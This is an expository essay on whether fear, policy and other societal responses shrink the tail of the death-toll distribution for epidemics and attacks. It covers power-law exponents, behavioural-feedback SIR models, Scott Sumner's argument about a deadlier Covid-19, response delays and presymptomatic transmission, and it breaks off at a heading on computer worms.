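# Whether society's response limits the damage of the worst epidemics and attacks

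## What a damage tail is, and what it would mean to cut it short

In response to large epidemics and attacks, people stay at home, governments close schools and borders, companies disconnect infected computers, and laboratories drop other work to look for a treatment. Some writers argue that this reaction grows with the danger, so the very worst outcomes are rarer or smaller than past disasters would suggest. Others doubt it. One version of the question is whether a disease ten times as deadly as Covid-19 would have killed ten times as many people.

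WHO's *World health statistics 2026* estimates that the world had 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from Covid-19. Ten times the larger figure is 221 million. The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in July 2020, suspected that a deadlier virus might have killed no more people than the real one, because people and governments would have done much more to stop it.

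The disagreement is about how many people a deadlier disease would infect. Deaths equal the number of people infected times the infection fatality rate, which is the share of infected people who die. For New York City in the spring of 2020, Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, estimated a rate of 0.06% at ages 18 to 45 and 4.7% above 75. A disease ten times as deadly at every age would kill 0.6% of the infected younger adults and 47% of the infected over-75s. Total deaths would rise tenfold if the same number of people caught it, but would stay the same if fear and policy cut infections to a tenth.

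### How often and how large

Researchers can't rerun the 2020 pandemic with a worse virus, so they study many events together. A damage distribution describes how often events of each size occur, with size measured in deaths, money or machines affected. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least about a thousand people. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000 people, while the Black Death killed about 137 million. Such rare, very large events make up the tail of a damage distribution.

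The exceedance probability for a given size is the chance that an event is at least that large. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, 25 of the 72 epidemics killed more than about 200,000 people, so the exceedance probability for that size is roughly 35%.

Under a power law, multiplying the size of an event by ten always divides the probability of exceeding that size by the same factor. The probability falls by the same factor from 10,000 deaths to 100,000 as it does from 10 million to 100 million. A power law has no typical size in the way that human height does. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record measured 272 centimetres, against a typical 180, which is nowhere near ten times the typical height.

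In symbols, the chance that an event reaches size x is (x/m)^−α, where m is the smallest size at which the law holds and α is the tail exponent, the number that fixes how fast the probability falls. With a tail exponent of 0.71, an event ten times as large is 10^−0.71 ≈ 0.195 times as likely, or about one fifth. With 1.4 the factor is about 0.04, or one twenty-fifth. The gap widens quickly: an event a hundred times as large is about one twenty-sixth as likely in the first case and about one six-hundredth in the second. Both exponents come from real data, 0.71 from the fit of Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, who measured size in deaths per thousand people per year, and 1.4 from the fit of Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, who measured deaths per attack.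 (Clauset and Woodard print 2.4. They describe the probability density at each size, and the exponent for exceedance is always one lower.)

An unbounded distribution with a tail exponent of 1 or below has an infinite mean. At 0.71, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the deaths per event by ten but divides the probability by only about five, so each tenfold range of sizes adds nearly twice as much to expected deaths as the one before, and the total grows without limit. At 1.4, each range adds only about 0.4 times as much as the one before, and the total converges. Any actual record has a finite average, but at exponents of 1 or below that average is a poor guide to the future, because one new event can kill far more people than all the earlier ones combined. Much of the expected harm then lies in events larger than any yet seen, so it matters a great deal whether something makes them rarer.

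### Three things that "response limits the tail" can mean

The weakest claim is that society's response shrinks every event by the same factor. A stronger claim is that it shrinks large events by a larger factor than small ones, since fear and effort grow with the danger. The strongest is that no event can exceed a certain size.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that without any reaction, epidemics above a million deaths would follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.71. The table shows what share of the epidemics that still kill at least a million people despite the reaction kill many more. In the case where large events shrink by more, deaths above a million grow only with the square root of what they would have been, so an epidemic that would otherwise have killed 100 million people kills 10 million.

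| Effect of the reaction | Share killing at least 10 million | Share killing at least 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 19.5% | 3.8% |
| Every event shrinks by half | 19.5% | 3.8% |
| Large events shrink by more | 3.8% | 0.14% |
| No event can exceed 50 million | 19.5% | 0% |

Halving every death toll saves half the lives and makes epidemics above any given size about 39% rarer. It doesn't change the shape of the tail, so a ten-million-death epidemic is still one fifth as likely as a million-death one. If larger events shrink by a larger proportion, the tail exponent in this example doubles to 1.42, and the mean becomes finite because the exponent is now above 1. A ceiling removes all events above a certain size and leaves moderate ones unchanged. From here on, "truncation" refers only to the last two cases, which change the tail's shape. It means that the largest events are less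 likely than the trend among smaller events predicts, or impossible if they exceed a hard upper limit.

Evidence that a response saved many lives does not by itself show truncation. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which unchecked spread of Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries as actually died. An eightfold reduction is consistent with all three claims. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the response to a worse disease would have reduced deaths eightfold again or eightyfold.

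The baseline is also a problem, because the historical record already includes the effects of the flight, fear and quarantine of its time. Any exponent fitted to it therefore describes epidemics after people had reacted. Someone who expects the future tail to be thinner than the fitted one has to argue that people would react more strongly to an unprecedented event than they did to the events in the record, or that modern societies react better.

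A downward bend in the data would not prove that reactions caused it either, because some distributions bend without any reaction. In the log-normal, for example, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and the exceedance probability falls ever faster as size grows. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics and found that distributions without a power-law tail might fit them equally well.

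No disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb set this limit at 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020, which is more than fifty times the toll of the Black Death. The limit makes the mean death toll finite, but it is not visible in the record, because a tail with a very distant limit looks the same as a tail with none until events come close to the limit. A reassuring limit would have to be far lower, and something other than population size would have to impose it.

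Whether the tail is cut short may also depend on the unit used to measure damage. A strict lockdown can reduce deaths while raising economic losses, so the tail could be cut short for deaths but grow heavier for economic losses. Excess deaths include part of this tradeoff, since they count people who died because the crisis disrupted ordinary health care.

### What makes an epidemic grow, and what might stop it

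The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed their behaviour. *Preparing for the Next Wave of COVID-19*, a paper from the first wave, gives an R0 of 1.5 to 3.5 for Covid-19, about 2 for Ebola and about 12 for measles. The susceptible population is the people or machines that can still be infected. It may include nearly everyone when a virus is new, but a computer worm can infect only machines with the flaw it exploits.

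The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects, given current immunity and behaviour. If behaviour stays the same, R equals R0 times the susceptible share of the population (*Statistical Modeling for the Prediction of Infectious Disease Dissemination*). If measles has an R0 of 12 and half the people are immune, R is 6.

An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Suppose R is 2, so each case infects two other people on average, and each case passes the infection on after five days. New infections then have a doubling time of five days, and after thirty days there are 64 times as many as at the start. Measures that lower R but leave it above 1 mostly delay the wave, as Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanics of Pandemics*.

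Four brakes come up again and again in arguments about the tail:

- Changed behaviour: people who see illness and death around them avoid contact, wear masks or stay at home.
- Emergency mobilisation: governments and companies produce tests, hospital beds, vaccines or software repairs much faster than they would in normal times.
- Quarantine: authorities separate people who are or may be infected from everyone else, much as a network operator cuts off infected machines.
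- Running out of susceptibles: each person who dies or recovers with immunity leaves the infection fewer people to reach.

These would not all affect the tail in the same way. Running out of susceptible people slows an epidemic regardless of how deadly the disease is. With an R0 of 3 and no change in behaviour, R reaches 1 when two thirds of the population are immune, whether the disease kills one infected person in a thousand or one in a hundred, but the deadlier disease has killed about ten times as many people by then. So running out of susceptible people caps infections, but the resulting cap on deaths rises with the infection fatality rate. A quarantine of fixed strictness has a similar weakness, because it cuts infections by the same factor for two diseases that spread equally well, even if one is deadlier.

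For large events to shrink by more than small ones, the reaction has to strengthen as the danger grows. Changed behaviour is the obvious candidate. *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (2025) simulated the effect of raising the death rate that applies when infections are widespread. People who chose their contacts with the risk in mind cut them sharply at the peak, and total deaths rose very slowly as that rate increased. In a model in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2020), a more transmissible disease can even produce a lower infection rate when the risk of infection is high enough, because the extra caution outweighs the extra contagiousness. Both results show that such a reaction is possible among people who see the danger and are able to act on it. Real people may see it late, and many cannot stay at home. Mobilisation and quarantine could also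 grow with the threat if governments tighten the rules and spend more as deaths mount, though there is a limit to how much a vaccine programme can be sped up.

### Attackers who watch the response

As a pathogen evolves, variants that spread better or escape immunity displace the others, and a response that worked against an early variant may fail against a later one. Unlike evolution, an attacker can watch the response and deliberately adjust to it, for example by choosing a method that would kill more people or waiting until hospitals are full.

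The US National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* made this point in criticising the department's 2006 estimate of bioterrorism risk. The department had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. That approach comes from the study of storms and reactor accidents. The committee wanted terrorists' decisions modelled as deliberate choices. In one of its proposals, the defender first makes investments too large to hide, the attacker sees them and picks the attack that will now do the most damage, and the defender then limits the harm with whatever is already in place. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, make the same distinction between hazards and adversaries who observe weaknesses and change their plans.

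Suppose one kind of attack would kill 10,000 people and another 9,000, and a new countermeasure reduces the first toll to 1,000. Against an attacker who picks between them at random, expected deaths fall from 9,500 to 5,000. Against one who wants the most deaths and knows about the countermeasure, they fall only from 10,000 to 9,000, because the attacker switches to the second kind. A countermeasure can therefore make a familiar kind of attack much less deadly while barely reducing the toll of the worst case. Past attacks are also a weaker guide to future ones, because they reflect what attackers chose to do against the defences of the time.

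The three-step model is deliberately pessimistic. Real attackers have limited money and skill, as the committee grants, and if an attacker wants something other than the highest possible death toll, the defender does better than the model predicts. How much a response can help also depends on how quickly the attack does its damage. A bomb kills before anyone can respond, so a response can only affect the next attack. An attack that spreads from person to person or from machine to machine takes longer, and the four brakes can limit its damage only if they take effect within that time.

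## Epidemic models in which people react to danger

### What immunity does on its own

The standard model of an epidemic, the SIR model, sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The recovered group includes the dead, who also no longer spread the disease. Infected people meet others at random and pass the infection on at a constant rate until they recover, and recovery brings lasting immunity. Fukuda, Kos and Wolf (2021), in *Epidemics with Behavior*, point out that people in this model have as many contacts at the height of an epidemic as when the disease is barely present.

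A short argument gives the share of the population, z, that has caught the disease by the end. An average infected person makes R0 contacts close enough to infect somebody. If a share z of the population catches the disease, those contacts come to R0 × z per head. They fall at random, so some people receive several and others none, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 z). The people who receive none are the ones who escape infection, so

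z = 1 − exp(−R0 z).

With an R0 of 2.5 the solution is about 0.89, meaning that 89% of people catch the disease. The herd immunity threshold, the immune share at which R falls to 1, is only 1 − 1/R0, or 60%. When the epidemic reaches that threshold, infections are at their peak, with about 23% of the population infected at once. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, but so many people are infected that another 29% of the population catches the disease before the epidemic ends. Epidemiologists call this excess the overshoot.

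The equation does not include the infection fatality rate, so deaths rise in proportion to that rate. In a country of ten million people, a disease with an R0 of 2.5 kills about 89,000 if it kills 1% of those it infects, and about 890,000 if it kills 10%.

### Letting deaths slow the spread

Capasso and Serio published the first model with a feedback from the epidemic to behaviour in 1978, according to *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025). Transmission in their model falls as the infected share of the population rises. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, had people react to deaths instead, which makes their version more useful for comparing diseases of different deadliness. In its simplest form, caution multiplies transmission by

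1 / (1 + D/Dc),

where D is the number of deaths per day and Dc is a tolerance level. When daily deaths reach Dc, transmission has halved. When they reach three times Dc, it is down to a quarter.

While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the effective reproduction number is R = R0 / (1 + D/Dc). It equals 1 when 1 + D/Dc = R0, which means

D = Dc (R0 − 1).

Daily deaths tend towards this level. When they are below it, people relax, R rises above 1 and deaths grow. When they are above it, people become more careful, R drops below 1 and deaths fall.

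In the same country of ten million, with an R0 of 2.5 and a tolerance level of 50 deaths a day, deaths settle at 75 a day. The infection fatality rate is no longer in the formula for deaths. It now determines only the number of infections, which is 7,500 a day if the disease kills 1% of the infected and 750 a day if it kills 10%.

Weitz and colleagues also modelled sharper reactions by raising D/Dc to a power k. With an R0 of 3 and the same tolerance level, their formula gives a plateau of 100 deaths a day for k = 1, about 71 for k = 2 and about 59 for k = 4. In their simulations, infections peaked long before herd immunity and then declined very slowly, because every fall in deaths made people a little less careful. They wanted to explain why Covid-19 deaths in many American states in the spring of 2020 fell much more slowly than they had risen.

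Any rule that makes transmission depend only on daily deaths, and lets it fall to 1/R0 of its normal level, gives a plateau in daily deaths that doesn't depend on the fatality rate. The result changes if people react to infections instead. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) uses the same formula with the infected share of the population in place of deaths. Infections then settle at a fixed level, so a disease ten times as deadly kills ten times as many people, unless people also become ten times as sensitive to each infection around them.

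Fukuda and colleagues offer a reason why they might. In their model, people weigh the discomfort of keeping their distance against the risk of infection, and the distance they choose is proportional to the number of infected people multiplied by the harm of catching the disease. If that harm doubles, half as many infected people are enough to produce the caution that brings R down to 1. So if death accounts for nearly all the harm, infections fall in proportion as the fatality rate rises, and daily deaths again end up at the same level. For a mild disease, where people mostly want to avoid a miserable week in bed, a higher fatality rate would change the total harm less, and infections would not fall enough to offset the rise in deaths per infection.

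### Sumner's claim about a deadlier Covid-19

The formula for the plateau puts the core of Scott Sumner's argument in mathematical form. In the July 2020 post on Econlib, Sumner described society's demand for safety as roughly unit elastic, which here would mean that when a disease becomes ten times as deadly, infections fall to about a tenth.

He supported this by comparing countries. At the time Germany had between a quarter and a sixth as many deaths per million people as Italy, France, Spain or the UK. If the virus had been five times as deadly, Sumner argued, those four countries might well have responded as effectively as Germany did to the real one, and so lost no more people than they actually did. Germany would have responded more like China. Taiwan had lost 0.3 people per million. If the disease had been fatal to nearly everyone who caught it, that rate would have been about a hundred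 times higher, or 30 per million, which is less than a twentieth of the British rate.

Sumner agreed that Germany did better than Italy against the same virus because Germans follow rules more readily and have a more capable government, but replied that this didn't show how Italy would have responded to a worse virus. Italy responded far more effectively in March and April 2020 than in February, even though its culture was the same.

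That reply is fair, but it doesn't fully support the claim. Sumner thought that even if Covid-19 had been as deadly as AIDS, Britain would have lost no more than the roughly 45,000 people it had lost by then. He put the real fatality rate at about 1%, which implies some 4.5 million British infections. To keep deaths at 45,000 with a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects, Britain would have had to hold infections to about 45,000, a hundredfold reduction. Taiwan's record shows that a rich society can keep infections that low. But we can only guess whether people in Britain would have changed their behaviour in time, which also depends on the delay between infection and death.

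One reader thought people would offset part of the extra danger but not all of it, because precautions are burdensome. Sumner answered that small changes in behaviour have large effects on the size of an epidemic, for instance if they push the reproduction number, R, from 1.1 to 0.9. According to the final size equation, an epidemic infects about 18% of the population when R is 1.1 and dies out when R is 0.9. But in the feedback model R doesn't stay at 0.9, because people relax as deaths fall and R climbs back to 1. To keep R below 1, a society needs rules or habits that persist after the fear fades, such as Taiwan had.

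Sumner himself doubted that the argument applied to poor, densely populated countries whose governments can do little, where perhaps no feasible response could have prevented disaster. But he thought it did hold for some developing countries, such as Vietnam.

He also accepted a counterexample from another reader, who imagined a virus that spreads through the air like Covid-19 or measles but has HIV's fatality rate and long silent period, which the reader put at a year. Nearly everyone would catch it before anyone knew there was something to fear. In the formula, D would stay at zero for the whole year, so R would stay at R0. If infections doubled every five days, they would grow from one person to eight billion in 33 doublings, or about five and a half months, though real growth would slow towards the end as susceptible people ran out. A third reader replied that no such disease has appeared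 in recorded history, so its probability must be very low. That may be right for natural diseases, but the counterexample still narrows Sumner's claim to diseases that people discover are deadly while most of the population is uninfected.

### Deaths until a vaccine arrives

The plateau sets the number of deaths per day, so the total depends on how long the plateau lasts. Immunity builds up in the meantime and lowers the plateau. If s is the share of the population still susceptible, daily deaths settle at Dc (R0 s − 1). A milder disease infects more people per death, so immunity builds up faster. The table applies this to the country of ten million, with an R0 of 2.5, a tolerance level of 50 deaths a day, lasting immunity and no births. It counts deaths from the start of the plateau and assumes that a vaccine ends the epidemic at once when it arrives.

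| Vaccine arrives after | Deaths if 1% of the infected die | Deaths if 10% of the infected die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 22,000 | 27,000 | 1.2 |
| Two years | 36,000 | 52,000 | 1.5 |
| Five years | 54,000 | 122,000 | 2.3 |
| Never | 60,000 | 600,000 | 10 |
| (No reaction at all) | 89,000 | 890,000 | 10 |

If a vaccine arrives after a year, Sumner's claim is nearly right in this model. The deadlier disease kills about a fifth more people than the milder one, whereas in the SIR model it would kill ten times as many. The gap widens if the vaccine takes longer, because the milder epidemic ends while the deadlier one continues. If no vaccine ever comes, the deadlier disease eventually kills ten times as many people, although this takes several decades.

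The "never" row reflects a general result that Fukuda and colleagues proved for their model. Once a disease has begun to spread, it always infects more people than the herd immunity threshold. If cases dwindled before infections reached that threshold, people would become less cautious and the epidemic would start again. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases*, found the same limit in a model where people adopt protection as infections rise and later drop it. More effective protection, or a larger share of cautious people, made the epidemic smaller until its final size equalled the threshold, but further increases made no difference.

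Caution that fades with the danger can therefore remove only the overshoot. At an R0 of 2.5, this cuts infections from 89% to 60% of the population, and the proportional reduction is the same whether the disease kills one in a hundred or one in ten. Such caution limits the tail only in the weakest of the three senses, because it leaves the tail's shape unchanged. A limit on deaths per day becomes a limit on total deaths only if a vaccine or treatment arrives.

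In a real country, people can also return to normal life if the last chain of infection dies out, even with most of the population still susceptible, as long as someone detects and contains the new cases that arrive from abroad. These equations rule out that outcome by construction, because they allow the number of infected people to fall to a thousandth of a person and then grow back.

### The contacts people can't give up

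The factor 1/(1 + D/Dc) approaches zero as deaths rise, but real contact stays well above zero because people still share homes, nurse the sick and need food that others must grow and deliver.

Suppose people can reduce their contacts to a quarter of normal but no further. For a disease with an R0 of 2.5, full caution lowers R to about 0.6, so a frightened population can make the epidemic shrink. With an R0 of 6, R falls only to 1.5, and the epidemic keeps growing however frightened people are. The final size equation with 1.5 in place of R0 gives about 58% infected. Deaths are again proportional to the fatality rate. In a country of ten million, about 58,000 people die if the disease kills 1% of those infected, and 580,000 if it kills 10%.

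Even 58% is optimistic, since it assumes that people keep their contacts at a quarter of the usual number until the epidemic ends. If they then returned to normal, with 42% of the population still susceptible, R would rise to about 2.5 and a new wave would begin.

The floor also matters for diseases that people can control. If a quarter of transmission is unavoidable and the other three quarters respond to deaths as before, the plateau at an R0 of 2.5 rises from 1.5 times the tolerance level to 4 times. At an R0 of 3.5 it rises from 2.5 times to 20 times, and at 4 no number of deaths is enough to bring R down to 1. As R0 approaches 4, far more people have to die each day before the rest are careful enough to stop the epidemic growing. In models without a floor, the plateau rises only linearly with R0.

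Cutting transmission to a quarter of normal may be easier than it sounds. *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni, 2023) makes the chance of infection depend on the activity of both people who meet, so transmission falls to a quarter when everyone halves their activity. But the lowest level of transmission a population can reach will differ between places, as in Sumner's exception for poor countries. If a population has to keep half of its normal transmission because people live crowded together and cannot afford to stop working, then even a disease with an R0 of 2.5 keeps an R of 1.25 and infects about 37% of people.

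### Who reacts, and for how long

In the simulations described so far, everyone reacts in the same way. *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models*, in which planners kept deaths from rising much when overwhelmed hospitals became more dangerous, also tested populations that mixed planners with other kinds of people. In its main example, the disease killed 2.08% of the population within 100 days when nobody reacted, and 1.42% when everyone planned ahead and chose their contacts in their own interest. When half the population planned and the other half ignored the disease, it killed about 1.7%, so half the people achieved more than half of the possible reduction. Replacing half of those planners with people who imitate the average behaviour around them raised deaths to about 1.9%.

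Inconsistent behavior did comparable harm. When everyone started as a planner but drifted at random in and out of careless and imitative phases lasting some weeks, the share of the population infected at the peak rose from 27% to about 38%. It was just under 50% when no one reacted at all.

The effect of people's reactions also depends on what they know. Nemati Fard and colleagues compared global awareness, in which people know how common the disease is in the whole population, with local awareness, in which they know which of their own contacts are infected. They simulated both in networks of 100,000 people, with an R0 of 3. Both lowered the peak by about the same amount. But when people strongly feared infection, local awareness almost suppressed the epidemic, while global awareness only slightly reduced the total number of infections.

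Local awareness works better because the neighbours of the first cases can withdraw while there are still only a few, whereas people who watch national figures see no cause for alarm until the disease has already spread widely. The result of Fukuda and colleagues doesn't apply here, because infection can die out in one cluster of people before it reaches the next. But everyone in the simulation learns immediately when a contact becomes infected. Nemati Fard and colleagues didn't simulate a delay, though they expected one to weaken local awareness far more than global awareness. If a disease spread before symptoms appeared, people would lack the early warning that makes local awareness so effective.

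Weitz and colleagues also modeled a reaction to the total number of deaths so far, which never fades because the total can't fall. If transmission depended on this total alone, with a tolerance level of 5,000 deaths and an R0 of 2.5, R would drop below 1 once 7,500 people had died, whatever the fatality rate, and stay there. More people would die after that point, but the epidemic would be shrinking even without a vaccine. This lasting caution would therefore limit total deaths, whereas reacting only to current deaths limits the number per day.

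However, Weitz and colleagues found that in 2020, people in most of the 17 American states they examined began to move around more before deaths had peaked. They could reproduce this by adding fatigue to the model, so that mobility returned to normal as total deaths rose. In this version, infections rose until herd immunity stopped them, unless people also changed their behaviour in some lasting way. If people made each contact safer for good, for example by wearing masks, the epidemic had a single peak soon after mobility reached its lowest point, as happened in nearly all of the states. Mobility alone is therefore an incomplete measure of how cautious people are.

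In Mohammed and Alsammani's model (*Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, 2026), awareness grows with the number of infected people and decays through fatigue, and aware people withdraw from contact for a while. Because nobody is afraid before the first cases, behaviour doesn't change R0 and can't prevent a disease from invading. Fatigue and responsiveness affect the long-run level of infection only through the ratio of fatigue to responsiveness. When that ratio is small, doubling fatigue roughly doubles the long-run number of infected people.

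This is another way to get unit elasticity. If people respond ten times as strongly to a disease ten times as deadly, and don't tire of responding any faster, infections fall to roughly a tenth and deaths stay about the same. Both conditions are assumptions about psychology that don't follow from the model.

In the model, infections can rise and fall in waves that repeat forever, because people who have withdrawn take time to return. *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025) also reports that delayed reactions alone can sustain waves, and in the simulations of Weitz and colleagues, the swings grew as the time from infection to death lengthened. The wave timings in Mohammed and Alsammani's simulations should not be taken literally, because they set births and deaths at 2% of the population per day, far above any human rate, as a convenient way to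 supply new susceptible people. They note that their formal results hold at any positive rate.

### What happens at R = 1

If people's reactions hold R near 1, the size of an outbreak becomes hard to predict. R = 1 is a critical point, the boundary between outbreaks that die out and outbreaks that take off, and chance has an unusually large effect there. An outbreak with R at exactly 1 can end after three cases or thirty thousand. By contrast, nearly all outbreaks stay small when R is well below 1, and those that survive their first few cases grow to a predictable size when R is well above 1.

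According to Radicchi and Bianconi (2020), *Epidemic plateau in critical SIR dynamics with non-trivial initial conditions*, the number of infections in an outbreak that starts from one case with R at 1 follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. (They give 1.5, the exponent of the probability density.) Each tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the chance of an outbreak at least that large to about a third. This tail is heavier than in either of the fits to real epidemics and terrorist attacks in the previous section.

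The power law holds only up to a cutoff that grows with the two-thirds power of the population. In a country of ten million, the cutoff is on the order of 50,000 infections, the average outbreak is in the hundreds, and the standard deviation is in the thousands. The largest outbreaks are therefore much smaller than the 8.9 million infections of an unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 2.5, but nobody could predict the size of the next outbreak from the average.

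This calculation assumes that R reaches 1 when only one person is infected, but societies usually react later. Radicchi and Bianconi found that the typical size of the subsequent outbreak grows with the square of the number of people infected when R reaches 1, as long as that number is small. If 100 people are infected at that point instead of 10, the subsequent outbreak is typically about a hundred times as large.

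They took it as given that containment measures had brought R to 1. Other models show how an epidemic could get there by itself, which physicists call self-organised criticality, and they do so by quite different mechanisms:

- Individual caution: Manrubia and Zanette (2021), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, simulated people who take fewer risks when more of the population is infected, and who regain confidence each time they are exposed and stay healthy. Infections came in waves of shrinking size, and R averaged closer to 1 the faster people regained their confidence. The model includes a floor on exposure, but a very low one, at no more than 2.5% per time step.
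- Government policy: Clauß and Kuehn (2022), in *Self-adapting infectious dynamics on random networks*, had a lockdown begin when infections passed an upper threshold and end when they fell below a lower one. R swung back and forth around 1.
- Differences in infectivity: in the model of Ariel and Louzoun (2021), in *Self-driven criticality in a stochastic epidemic model*, nobody reacts to anything. Each person's chance of catching the disease from an infected person changes at random over time, and at any moment a few people have a very high chance. The disease infects those people first, which pulls R down, until random change puts others in their place and R recovers.

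The difference matters for the worst epidemics because fear and policy can grow with the fatality rate, whereas the random changes in Ariel and Louzoun's model don't depend on it. If those changes held R near 1, a disease ten times as deadly would infect just as many people and kill ten times as many. Manrubia and Zanette point out that R stayed close to 1 in many countries after the first waves of Covid-19, and attribute this to people's uncoordinated reactions. But Ariel and Louzoun's mechanism produces the same pattern, so an R near 1 isn't by itself evidence that people were responding to danger.

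A society that reacts might also not show the power law at all. Radicchi and Bianconi's calculation keeps transmission fixed however many people are infected. When people react to deaths, R is 1 only at the plateau. It drops below 1 when deaths rise by chance and climbs above 1 when they fall, which should damp the largest swings. Clauß and Kuehn expected power-law outbreak sizes in systems that switch measures on and off, but they left that as a conjecture for others to test.

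## How fast a response has to be

In most of the models above, people react to danger as soon as it appears. Real countermeasures take time, and the harm keeps growing until they take effect. If it doubles at a steady pace, it multiplies by

2^(response delay / doubling time)

between the start of harmful spread and the moment when countermeasures slow it. The formula works for infected people and for compromised computers, as long as most of the possible victims are still susceptible.

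Suppose infections with a disease double every three days and doctors notice it only through deaths, 21 days after infection. In that time infections double seven times, a 128-fold increase. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, the first death implies about 100 infections three weeks ago and 12,800 today. If it kills 10%, the first death implies about ten infections then and 1,280 today. A deadlier disease is noticed while fewer people have it, which helps Sumner's argument. But in both cases about 128 of the people already infected will die, and caution after the first death can't prevent that.

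Three days is a realistic doubling time for an epidemic. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) found that confirmed cases doubled about every three days or faster in most of the European countries studied before governments intervened. After the UK told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, cases kept growing exponentially for nine days and rose about eightfold, or three doublings. Pellis and colleagues point out that at that pace, doubling a region's hospital capacity gains it three days.

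Because cases grow exponentially, responding a little sooner can prevent many infections. If cases double every three days and tests reveal them 12 days after infection instead of 21, they will have grown 16-fold rather than 128-fold. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a simulation study, shows how much can depend on detecting an outbreak at all. An escaped virus with an R0 below 1.5 had a less than 10% chance of causing an epidemic, and most of that risk came from outbreaks that nobody detected. When the authorities noticed in time, they contained nearly every outbreak, typically after about three infections.

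The formula also gives the time available to respond. To keep an outbreak that starts with 100 infections below 100,000, a country has ten doublings, or 30 days if the disease doubles every three days. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. If a worm doubles every ten seconds, roughly the pace of the Slammer worm of 2003, and 360,000 machines have the flaw it exploits, it reaches 1% of them in about two minutes and half of them in about three. Engineers who need an hour to respond can repair machines and prepare for the next worm, but by then this one has spread as far as the number of vulnerable machines allows.

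Delays also vary from one event to the next, and this alone can produce a power law in the size of events. If an outbreak keeps doubling until it is stopped, and responders have a 39% chance of stopping it in each doubling time, whatever its size, then 61% of the outbreaks that reach a given size grow to at least twice that size, 37% to four times and about a fifth to ten times. These sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.71, the value that Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics. A 50% chance of stopping the outbreak in each doubling time gives an exponent of 1, and with any lower chance the mean size is infinite.

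### Infections that happen before symptoms

A health service can isolate people when they fall ill, but some of them have already infected others by then. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when this defeats isolation. They defined θ (theta) as the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms or comes from people who never develop any. An average case infects R0 people, and R0 × θ of those infections happen before anyone can see that the person is ill. Perfect isolation at the first symptom prevents all the others. The outbreak therefore shrinks only if

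R0 × θ < 1.

If isolation prevents only a share ε of the transmission after symptoms, the reproduction number becomes R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four infections from published studies. The table's last column follows from their θ values, since perfect isolation works up to an R0 of 1/θ.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation can control |
|---|---|---|---|
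| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | below 11% | at least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | at least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | 1 to about 5 | above 80% | at most 1.25 |

SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from Asia in 2003, was the easiest to control. Patients shed the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. Perfect isolation could control the disease even at the highest estimates of its R0, around 7. Isolation alone might fail against smallpox, but Fraser and colleagues found that it would succeed if health workers also traced and quarantined each patient's contacts. Influenza would be very hard to control even with both measures, because so much transmission happens before symptoms and the two-day incubation period would leave almost no time to trace contacts. The R0 of 21 for influenza is an upper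 bound from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

These are best cases, with no delay between the first symptom and isolation. To include a delay, Fraser and colleagues count all transmission before isolation in θ, whether or not the person has symptoms yet. Late in Hong Kong's SARS outbreak, patients still took two days or more to reach hospital, though this was much faster than at the start. SARS could be controlled despite such a delay, but if someone with influenza finishes the working day before going home, a good part of the infectious period has already passed.

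R0 alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a disease is to stop. Pellis and colleagues compare two diseases. One has an R0 of 4 and spreads mostly after symptoms appear, while the other has an R0 of 2 and spreads mostly before. Sick people can stop the first by staying at home. Stopping the second requires quarantining people who seem healthy, which is much more disruptive. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, name transmission from people without symptoms as a key reason why the Covid-19 virus still circulates while SARS is gone. Mass testing can help control a disease that spreads this way, because it finds infected people who feel well.

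The condition does not include the infection fatality rate. Thompson and colleagues note that severe or distinctive symptoms make cases easier to find, so a deadlier disease may still be easier to contain. But this helps only if the symptoms come early. HIV was nearly always fatal before treatment existed, but Fraser and colleagues conclude that isolation and contact tracing based on the symptoms of AIDS would have done little to slow its early spread.

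### Stopping a computer worm

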